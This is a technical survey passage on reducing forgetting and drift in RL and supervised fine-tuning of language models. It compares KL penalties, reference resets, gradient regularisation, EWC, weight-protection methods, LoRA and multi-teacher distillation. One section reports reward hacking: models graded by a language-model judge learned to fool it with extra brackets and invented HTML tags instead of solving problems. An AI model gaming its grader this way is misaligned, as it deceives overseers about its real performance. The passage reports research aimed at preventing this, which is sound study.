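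Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* replies that this reasoning applies to base models without supervised fine-tuning. The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason at length, and found that a small penalty made training more stable and slowed the fall in entropy.

A penalty can also stabilise training when rollouts are stale. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, with the sampler lagging well behind the trainer. Training became unstable without a penalty but remained stable with either the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss, at a β of only 0.005.

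Whether the penalty is useful may depend on how far the developers can trust the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the final answer, and the other from a 1.5B language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response. The table shows test accuracy, including results for gradient regularisation, which they propose as an alternative to the penalty.

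| Reward and model | Before RL (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient regularisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the program, the KL penalty did not help, and it held back the smaller model. With the judge, the 1.5B model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when it was trained without a penalty. Models trained this way learned to fool the judge, for example with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers did not tune β in these experiments, so a smaller value might have held back the 0.5B model less.

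Developers of large models partly follow this division. Ackermann and colleagues report that developers who use checkable rewards have generally removed the penalty, citing GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. Kimi K2's developers kept a penalty for stability, but it didn't measure distance from a fixed model. The reports on all three models date from 2025. As of November 2026, Lambert's book still described the penalty as standard for training on human preferences.

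### Resetting the reference

The Nvidia researchers kept the penalty but replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, and reset the optimiser at the same time. They usually did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving. They trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, a broader mix than in most RL experiments.

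*Scaling Up RL* describes eight consecutive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total, or roughly three weeks on the 32 GPUs used:

| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started without instruction-following data | Scores rose, then became unstable |
| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Answers suddenly grew longer and repeated themselves |
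| 4 and 5 | Penalised answers that did not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, then progress slowed |
| 6 and 7 | Doubled rollouts per prompt to 32, two resets | Scores and answer length rose |
| 8 | Doubled the length limit to 16,000 tokens, returned to 16 rollouts | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

By the end, average pass@1 had risen by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 14 in programming. It rose by 55 points on logic puzzles, but part of that gain came from learning to put answers in the required tags.

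Run 2 is the best evidence for resets because the settings stayed the same, but the researchers changed the reference and the optimiser state together, so either could have restored progress. Later resets often coincided with other changes. A separate comparison tested the KL penalty against standard GRPO without one. The KL penalty, clip-higher and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced entropy collapse.

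The penalty in this recipe is very weak. At β = 0.0001, a KL of 100 over a whole answer lowers the reward by as much as a drop of one percentage point in accuracy. Yet the researchers saw the KL term come to dominate the loss, perhaps partly because of the k3 estimate. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it one in a million, $\rho$ is 500,000. After multiplying by β, that token's gradient has a weight of about 50, whereas advantages are typically around 1. The policy rarely samples such a token, but a batch here can contain millions of tokens.

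In theory, resets should do no more than weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if every round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds produce

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is also the best policy for a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the earlier example, five rounds at β = 0.5 raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to above 0.99, exactly as one round at β = 0.1 does. A reset therefore also stops the penalty from keeping the policy close to the original model, and the new reference lacks whatever the model has forgotten by then.

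Ackermann and colleagues found that resets nonetheless worked better than a weaker penalty. They used a learned reward to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and reset the reference model at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. The table shows how often a stronger reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference (%) | With resets (%) |
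|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the runs with resets. Dividing β by 2, then 3 and so on, whenever a reset would have occurred, improved the results but not enough to match resets. The run with resets and the run with a low fixed β scored similarly on the reward used in training, but the run with resets scored much higher on the stronger reward model.

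The researchers think resets work by leading the policy to regions where the learned reward is more accurate. In each round, the gradient norm and the reward model's error on the policy's own answers kept falling after the reward levelled off. They also suggest that a recent reference keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, which a shrinking penalty on distance from the original model cannot do. Resets were less successful on a set of general instructions, where they beat an ordinary KL penalty for a 0.5B model but did slightly worse at 1.5B and clearly worse at 3B.

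### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularisation aims for the same effect without a reference model. It maximises

$$J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) - \kappa\,\|\nabla J_{\text{reward}}(\pi)\|^2$$

where $J_{\text{reward}}$ is the average reward and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term favours broad peaks in the reward over narrow ones. If one peak curves 100 times as sharply as another, the gradient at the same small distance from its top is 100 times as large, and the penalty is 10,000 times as large. Ackermann and colleagues argue that narrow peaks are often errors in the reward, such as a formatting trick that fools a judge. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and the method would not avoid a broad region where the reward is wrong.

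To apply the penalty, the software calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and calculates the gradient again on the same rollouts. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller. In the mathematics experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent sampling the rollouts.

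The method gave the best accuracy in all four GSM8K comparisons above. On the general instructions, it raised the 3B model's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no penalty.

Gradient regularisation also reduced a form of forgetting within a training run. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on competition mathematics without a penalty, its accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest group kept rising slightly. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group reached 16.2%.

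These tests cover only the tasks used in training. Nothing in the method keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, so it is not yet clear whether the method protects abilities that training doesn't use.

### Clipping supervised updates

Supervised training can limit drift too. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrowed PPO's clipping for this. They treat every token in the example answers as having an advantage of 1, so the clipped objective becomes

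$$\min(w_t,\; 1+\varepsilon)$$

Here $w_t$ is again the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability in a recent copy of the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.28$, training stops pushing up a token's probability when it is 28% higher than in the copy, and can resume when the software refreshes the copy. A token that starts with a probability of 0.001 would need about 28 refreshes to reach 0.9, so the model learns unfamiliar phrasing gradually. The clipped tokens were mostly words common in long written reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively".

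The researchers trained two chat models on long mathematical solutions using ordinary SFT, SFT plus a KL penalty, and the clipped method. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and seven others, including IFEval.

| Model and method | Mathematics average (%) | Other tests average (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
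| SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Clipped SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| Clipped SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

Clipping lowered the mathematics score by about one point and preserved most of the ability to follow instructions. The KL penalty barely helped, though the researchers report results for only one penalty strength. For Qwen, they compared the clipped model after 1,300 steps with the ordinary SFT model after 700, so the clipped model kept more of its abilities despite training for longer.

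The protection disappeared when training began with a period of ordinary SFT. This warm-up produced the best mathematics averages, 48.2% for Qwen and 38.4% for Llama, but IFEval fell to 55.1% and 33.1%. Even a limited period of unclipped training was apparently enough to weaken instruction following.

The copy also has to be refreshed during training. When Zhu and colleagues never refreshed it, Qwen's IFEval score rose slightly to 76.5%, but its AIME 2024 score rose only from 11.3% to 13.0%. Refreshing it every four steps raised the AIME score to 22.5% and still left IFEval at 72.1%.

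Later RL on mathematics did not repair the damage from ordinary SFT. After this RL, the Qwen model that began with ordinary SFT scored 53.9% on IFEval, and the one that began with clipped SFT scored 73.7%. For Llama, the scores were 31.9% and 71.0%. The models that began with clipped SFT also finished about one point higher in mathematics, although they had been slightly behind before RL.

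## Limiting which weights change and by how much

A KL penalty protects a model's behaviour only on the prompts used to compute it, and an RL run normally has no prompts from old tasks. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so limiting changes to the weights can protect old abilities without replaying old data. The hard part is finding which weights those abilities depend on.

### From KL divergence to a weight penalty

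Suppose training moves the weights by a small amount $\delta$ from their old values. Expanding the KL divergence from the old model to the new one gives no first-order term, because a model's average gradient on its own answers is zero. On an old prompt $x$, this leaves the second-order term:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,\delta_k^2, \qquad F_k = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2\right]$$

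$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over old prompts. It has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store, so most methods keep only the diagonal entries $F_k$. A weight has high Fisher information if a small change to it would noticeably change the probabilities the old model assigns to its answers.

For example, a model with two weights might answer "yes" with probability $\sigma(2w_1 + 0.1w_2)$. Both weights start at 0, so the probability of "yes" starts at 50%. The Fisher information is 0.25 × 2² = 1 for $w_1$ and 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 for $w_2$. Moving $w_1$ by 0.2 therefore produces a KL divergence of about 0.02, compared with about 0.00005 for moving $w_2$ by the same amount.

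Suppose a new task needs the sum $w_1 + w_2$ to rise by 1. Gradient descent on the new task moves each weight by 0.5, which changes the old behaviour by a KL of 0.13. A squared penalty weighted by Fisher information is 400 times as large for a change in $w_1$ as for an equal change in $w_2$, so almost all of the change goes to $w_2$ and the KL is only about 0.001. An equal penalty on both weights would still split the change evenly.

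Keeping only the diagonal loses some information. Raising $w_1$ by 0.2 and lowering $w_2$ by 4 leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the diagonal formula gives a KL of 0.04. The approximation also holds only for small changes, which may be one reason Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting only loosely in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, built a training method on this penalty and called it elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It minimises

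$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{old},k})^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to each weight according to its estimated importance to earlier tasks. A small network was trained on several versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Ordinary training soon ruined performance on the earlier versions. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next version. With EWC, the network learned new versions and still performed well on the old ones.

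They also trained RL agents on ten Atari games in turn and gave each agent a total score, where 10 meant at least human level in every game. Agents without EWC stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. The EWC agents also replayed recent experience from each game and had a few weights reserved for each one, so the penalty was only part of their protection against forgetting. In the later NetHack experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, EWC preserved more skill than plain RL but less than either KL-based method.

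EWC requires a lot of computation and memory for large models. Estimating the Fisher information takes extra gradient calculations on old data, which developers may not have. The software must also store an old value and a Fisher value for every weight. At four bytes per number, that is 32 gigabytes for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 8 terabytes for one with a trillion.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

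Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), which Luo, Wang and colleagues propose in *RL Forgets!*, avoids calculating Fisher information. It assumes that the weights that moved most during an earlier task are the ones that matter most to it. Training works as follows:

1. The model learns the first task with GSPO and no weight penalty.
2. The software measures how far each weight moved during that task.
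3. In each weight matrix, it adds the weights that moved most to a protected set. The share is 2.5% for the 4B and 8B models and 10% for the 2B model.
4. During the next task, a penalty discourages the protected weights from moving away from their values at the start of that task.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat after every task, and the protected set only grows.

If $S$ is the protected set and $\tilde\theta$ holds the weights at the start of the current task, the loss is

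$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k|$$

with $\lambda = 100$. The method needs the previous checkpoint and a list of protected weights, but no old data and no extra gradients.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B on the five MRCL tasks. The two middle rows change one part of CPO at a time.

| Method | Right after learning (%) | End of sequence (%) |
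|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO with a random protected set | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| CPO with a squared penalty | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

CPO prevented most of the forgetting and hardly slowed learning. More than half of its advantage over GSPO came from navigation, where its final accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 43.2% for GSPO. CPO also finished ahead with the 8B model (67.5% against 55.6%) and the 2B model (53.8% against 49.9%), although the 2B model still lost most of its navigation ability.

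On the 11 outside benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 64.3% after CPO, compared with 50.9% after GSPO and 59.5% before any training. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that useful skills from each task accumulate when later tasks don't erase them. The average includes one large loss, on everyday scenes (RealWorldQA), where the score fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

The form of the penalty matters because an absolute penalty pulls on a weight with the same force however far the weight has moved, while a squared penalty pulls very weakly at first. The squared version used a coefficient of 100,000. If it averages over the protected weights in the same way as CPO's absolute penalty, it pulls less than CPO's until a weight has moved by 0.0005, which takes about 100 steps in the same direction at the learning rate in these runs. Luo, Wang and colleagues checked that the squared penalty was active, but a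 larger coefficient might have narrowed the gap.

### Are the weights that moved the ones that matter?

The random set did little better than no protection, so movement clearly carries useful information. It is less clear that it measures Fisher information.

Luo, Wang and colleagues prove that a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher information times a factor $C_k$, which depends on how noisy the weight's gradients are and how consistently they point the same way. If $C_k$ is similar for all weights, those with higher Fisher information are expected to move further. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam. Adam rescales each weight's updates, so how far a weight moves depends more on the consistency of its gradients than on their size.

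*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt CPO's assumption. It examines "principal" weights, the largest entries left after reducing a weight matrix to its few strongest directions. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights sharply damages reasoning. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and near-zero weights more often. If principal weights have high Fisher information, RL tends not to change the most important weights. This doesn't directly contradict CPO's assumption, because the study counted every visible change, whereas CPO selects the largest ones.

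CPO could also work simply because it protects the weights that changed during the last task. Those weights hold what the model just learned, and the next task would probably change many of them again. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared two RL runs that used different algorithms and data on a 7B model. Of the weights that changed in one run, 59% also changed in the other, compared with 23% expected by chance. Protecting such weights would preserve recently learned tasks even if the weights had little to do with the model's older abilities. Comparing CPO with a version that chooses which weights to protect by their measured Fisher information would help distinguish the two explanations.

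### Does RL change only a small part of the network?

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. They suggested that RL may preserve old abilities because it updates far fewer weights.

The sparse updates have been attributed mainly to training on answers close to the model's own. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference training of another 7B model on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

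Two models were also retrained with updates restricted to the weights that had changed in the original run. They matched or beat the original models on every test, and over 90% of their weights were within 0.00001 of the original models' values. Updating only those weights was therefore enough to learn the new task, but this doesn't show that the other weights received no updates in the original run.

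Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to the BF16 number format. When they repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed equally well and the sparsity disappeared. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a new value. With a learning rate of 0.000003, this takes about 20 Adam steps in the same direction. Small updates can accumulate until the BF16 value changes if the software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, but software that stores only BF16 weights can round every one of them away.

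Later measurements support this explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had non-zero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the effect of each number format while training Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO:

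| Format | Weights that change per step (%) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46 |
| FP16 | 2.43 |
| BF16 | 0.61 |
| FP8 | 0.07 |

In *AuroraRL* (2026), most weights of Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, while most single updates are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001.

Many more changes become visible over a whole run. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues recounted the changed weights with a stricter test, because Mukherjee and colleagues had ignored differences below 0.00001, which can hide real changes in very small weights. In the RL models they examined, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT. Only 38% were unchanged in a 1.5B model trained with RL for over 3,000 steps on varied tasks, so "a small subnetwork" poorly describes the weights that change in a long run.

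Zhu, Zhang and colleagues agree that rounding makes the updates look sparse, and most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding alone can't explain why separate RL runs on the same model change many of the same weights. To test whether the cause lies in the pretrained weights, they changed the weights in some layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in a way that kept the model's outputs the same. In those layers, the overlap between runs fell to the level of chance.

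RL updates nearly every weight, but rounding hides the smallest changes, and the pretrained weights influence where the visible changes occur. Because the sparsity of the updates depends so much on the number format, it is unlikely to be why RL causes less forgetting. The small size of the updates could still be part of the reason.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix $W$:

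$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, then $A$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 16, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many as $W$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

For an input $h$ to the layer, $Bh$ contains only $r$ numbers, and the adapter has no effect if they are all zero. LoRA therefore restricts which inputs can produce a change in the layer's output, but not the size of that change.

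Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. LoRA used rank 256, which is unusually high. The table gives the best score on the new task and the average score on three tests of common sense and science, taken at or near the end of training.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | 26.3 / 54.5 | 22.4 / 61.7 |
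| Mathematical web pages | 29.3 / 61.3 | 20.3 / 61.6 |
| Mathematics questions with answers | 64.2 / 55.9 | 63.4 / 56.7 |

When trained on programming questions with answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched the best score of full fine-tuning and forgot less. After four epochs it scored 49.8%, compared with 35.8% at rank 16. Higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more. LoRA gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, but full fine-tuning was slightly better for mathematics, so LoRA forgot less partly because it learned less.

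*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods fit the new task equally well, so weaker learning of the new task isn't the only reason LoRA forgets less. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning in a test on RoBERTa-base, a small older model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still forgets substantially, and that a penalty similar to EWC on the adapter weights recovered about 4 percentage points. This penalty needs far fewer computing resources than one on all the model's weights because it requires importance estimates only for the adapter.

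LoRA doesn't seem to learn less than full fine-tuning in RL. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues note that Thinking Machines found even rank 1 can match it. This is plausible because RL provides so little information. Thinking Machines' example run provided 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for one matrix of this size has 8,192 weights, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each, so three such adapters could hold more than the run provided.

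Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL's updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This doesn't rule out such a small adapter, because rounding alone can produce a rank that high. If software rounds each entry of a rank-1 change separately, the rounding errors follow no simple pattern and can raise the rank to the maximum.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that initializes its adapter with the strongest directions of the original weight matrix. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and training often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. They scored these runs only on mathematics, so the results don't show whether LoRA further reduces forgetting when RL already causes little of it.

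### Averaging the weights before and after training

A developer can also reduce the change after training is over, by averaging the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With LoRA, this only means multiplying the adapter by $a$. Near the old weights, KL on old tasks grows with the square of the distance, so it falls to $a^2$ of its full value. If training reached a minimum of the new task's loss and that loss is also quadratic, the averaged model keeps $1-(1-a)^2$ of the improvement:

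| $a$ | Improvement kept (%) | KL on old tasks kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 94 | 56 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and are probably optimistic for RL. If the run stopped while the loss was still falling steadily, going halfway between the two models would keep only about half of the improvement. The loss could also be higher between the models than at either end, so a developer should test several values of $a$, which takes little compute because it requires no further training.

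Averaging shrinks every change by the same proportion, however important the weight is. In the two-weight example, halving the changes reduces the KL from 0.13 to 0.03 but leaves the new task only partly learned. With the Fisher penalty, the KL falls to 0.001 and the new task is still fully learned. But averaging does not require estimating which weights matter, so it cannot protect the wrong ones by mistake.

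The result also has to be stored in a more precise format than BF16. Many weights may have moved by only one BF16 step during RL, and no BF16 number lies between the old and new values, so rounding an intermediate value to BF16 would either undo the change or restore it in full.

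## Ordering training stages and merging specialist models

Each stage of training can overwrite what the model learned in earlier stages, so the order of the stages affects what the final model can do. To train one model on many kinds of RL task, developers can mix all the tasks in one run, train on them one after another, or train a separate specialist for each and then combine the specialists. Several developers of large open models chose the last approach in 2026.

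### Mid-training

Mid-training comes between general pretraining and the later SFT and RL stages. The model still predicts the next token, but more of the data is mathematics, code and worked reasoning. This should make RL less disruptive, because a model that can already reason through some problems needs to change less. Web text also stays in the mixture, so training still exercises the model's older abilities.

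*Motif 3* (2026) describes a gradual version of this shift. The South Korean company Motif Technologies trained a 314-billion-parameter model on 12.5 trillion tokens and continuously shifted the data mixture from web text towards science, mathematics, code and reasoning. It kept reasoning data below 5% of the total to keep the model from becoming too specialised.

Scores can still fall when the data mixture changes. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company Upstage trained a 250-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of general data, then on the best 1 trillion of them. A third phase of 0.9 trillion tokens added long documents, reasoning data and agent data. The average score on more than 50 tests rose during the second phase but fell slightly during the third, which the team attributes to the change in data. Merging four checkpoints more than made up for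 the drop.

The last phase also extended the model's context to a million tokens, so the new reasoning data may not have caused the drop. Merging can also average out noise in the weights, so the higher score doesn't prove the model regained something it had lost. Neither company compares RL with and without mid-training, which would directly test whether mid-training reduces later forgetting.

### Supervised fine-tuning after RL

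Developers usually run SFT before RL. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, cite earlier work in which performance dropped sharply when training switched from RL back to SFT. They suggest that SFT overwrites what the model learned from RL because SFT makes larger updates. In their own runs, SFT changed the weights in every layer much more than RL did.

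Yuan and colleagues also tested how many of these weight changes the models needed. Undoing a random half of the changes after training lowered average accuracy on six reasoning tests from 35.5% to 29.9% for RL, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% for SFT. Ignoring a random half of the gradient at every step lowered accuracy by 4.2 points with RL and 0.7 with SFT. They conclude that many of SFT's changes are redundant, while nearly all of RL's changes, which are smaller, are necessary. Another possibility is that the RL model was still improving when training stopped, so undoing half of its changes also undid recent progress.

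Their remedy, MIFO, alternates between RL and SFT:

1. During RL, the software collects problems that the model rarely solves, along with correct solutions from a stronger model or a person.
2. When it has enough of them, training switches to SFT on those solutions. The loss counts only the tokens where the model is most uncertain.
3. During SFT, the weight matrices that RL changed most stay frozen. They are free to change again in the next round of RL.

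With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT followed by RL averaged 33.5% on the six tests, and simply alternating the two averaged 34.0%. Alternating averaged 39.2% when the SFT loss was restricted to uncertain tokens, 38.4% with freezing, and 40.0% with both. With the 7B model, MIFO scored 54.3% and SFT followed by RL scored 49.3%. SRFT, which combines the SFT and RL losses in a single stage, scored 54.1% but used far more data.

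These scores measure the result of the whole recipe, not how much RL skill each SFT phase erased. Freezing also makes the SFT updates smaller overall, so the gain may not depend on which matrices are frozen. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that RL could overwrite SFT instead if RL made the larger updates.

### All tasks together, in sequence or apart

Nvidia began the RL training of Nemotron 3 Ultra with a single run on a mix of tasks, including terminal use, office work, mathematics, safety and chat. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that scores rose on 10 of 11 benchmarks compared with the SFT model and fell from 85.1 to 84.5 on the other, a mathematics test. Mixing the tasks seems to have prevented training on any one of them from doing much damage to performance on the others.

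The weakness of a joint run is that each kind of task gets little training. Nvidia used 512 prompts per update, with 16 rollouts for each. If 100 environments shared those prompts equally, each would supply about five. Motif Technologies rejected a joint run because some graders are much slower than others, rewards vary by different amounts, and a problem with one reward can disrupt training on unrelated tasks.

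Training on one domain after another gives each domain its own training run and lets a developer add abilities to a model already in use. But later stages can erase what the model learned in earlier ones, as happened on the five MRCL tasks. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) cites a comparison in which sequential RL scored 0.775 and combining specialists scored 0.937, where 0 is the starting model's performance and 1 is that of each domain's own specialist.

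Developers who train in sequence can repair some of the damage afterwards. According to Qiu, GLM-5's training ends with a distillation stage that uses the final checkpoint of every earlier stage as a teacher. Nemotron-Cascade 2's training has a similar stage in the middle of its sequence of RL runs.

Training specialists separately avoids both problems, since each has its own data and settings and none has to stay good at the others' tasks, but combining them is difficult. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Xiaomi model, proposes using all the specialists as teachers for one student model, which trains on its own answers, instead of merging the specialists' weights or collecting a fixed set of their answers. *MOPD* (2026) reports that the resulting 309-billion-parameter model matched or beat the relevant specialist on most benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4's developers used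 more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

### How several teachers train one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation works as follows:

1. Developers make copies of one starting model and train each copy on a different group of tasks.
2. The student, often the same starting model, answers prompts from all the groups.
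3. Software sends each answer to the specialist for that prompt. The specialist writes nothing, but calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in the student's answer.
4. The update makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave it a lower one.

For the token $y_t$ that the student sampled, the training signal is

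$$d_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This replaces the advantage in the RL loss, so every token gets its own score instead of sharing one with the whole answer.

Suppose a student working on a software bug has a 60% chance of editing the code next, a 30% chance of running the tests and a 10% chance of doing something else. The specialist's probabilities are 20%, 70% and 10%. If the student edits, the signal is log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10, and the update makes editing less likely. If it runs the tests, the signal is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and testing becomes more likely. The loss at this point is the reverse KL from student to teacher:

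$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.405$$

The average signal is the negative of this KL, so training on sampled tokens reduces the KL on average. Like a KL penalty computed token by token, the signal doesn't account for how each token affects the text that follows.

Because the student writes the answers, it learns in the situations its own choices lead to, including its mistakes. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) explains that training on recorded specialist answers avoids sampling from the student, but covers only situations the specialists encountered.

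Motif 3 is a well-documented example. The team trained six specialists with GRPO, covering tool use, professional documents, mathematics, code and science, chat, and long texts. The long-text specialist also learned when to decline a question. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for not attempting the question and 0 for a wrong one. A seventh specialist learned software engineering through SFT on successful solutions.

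The general SFT model then became the student. Each update used one answer to each of 512 prompts, with no reward from the original graders. The software skipped tokens whose probability differed too much between the sampler and the trainer, and the mixture-of-experts routers stayed frozen. The published benchmark table compares the final model with other companies' models but not with its own teachers, so it doesn't show how much performance was lost in combining them.

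### Matching one token or the whole vocabulary

The Motif team used only the probability of the sampled token. Upstage instead compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary at every position. This removes the noise from sampling a single token, but sending all those probabilities between machines requires transferring a lot of data. To reduce this, Upstage's software sends the teacher's final activation, which has 4,096 numbers, and recalculates the probabilities where the student is training. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that uses forward KL to compare probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped together.

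Experiments have given conflicting results on whether it is better to match the teacher on the sampled token alone or on more of its distribution. In *MOPD*, Qwen3-30B-A3B got a normalised score of 0.937 with the sampled token and 0.909 with a set of top tokens. Nvidia also got worse results on some agent tasks when it matched more than the sampled token. Its researchers suspect that a teacher's full distribution is unreliable on text that the teacher would rarely have written. But in *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that using the sampled token alone recovered much less of the specialists' improvement than using the top 32 tokens plus a single group for all other tokens. Leaving out that group did almost as much harm as using the sampled token alone, so the details of the approximation seem to matter.

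Developers can also add the original task reward to the distillation signal. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi did this for MiMo-V2.5 so that the student could surpass its teachers. Upstage left the reward out. Each specialist had already learned from it, and without it the student has to generate only one answer per prompt instead of a group to compare.

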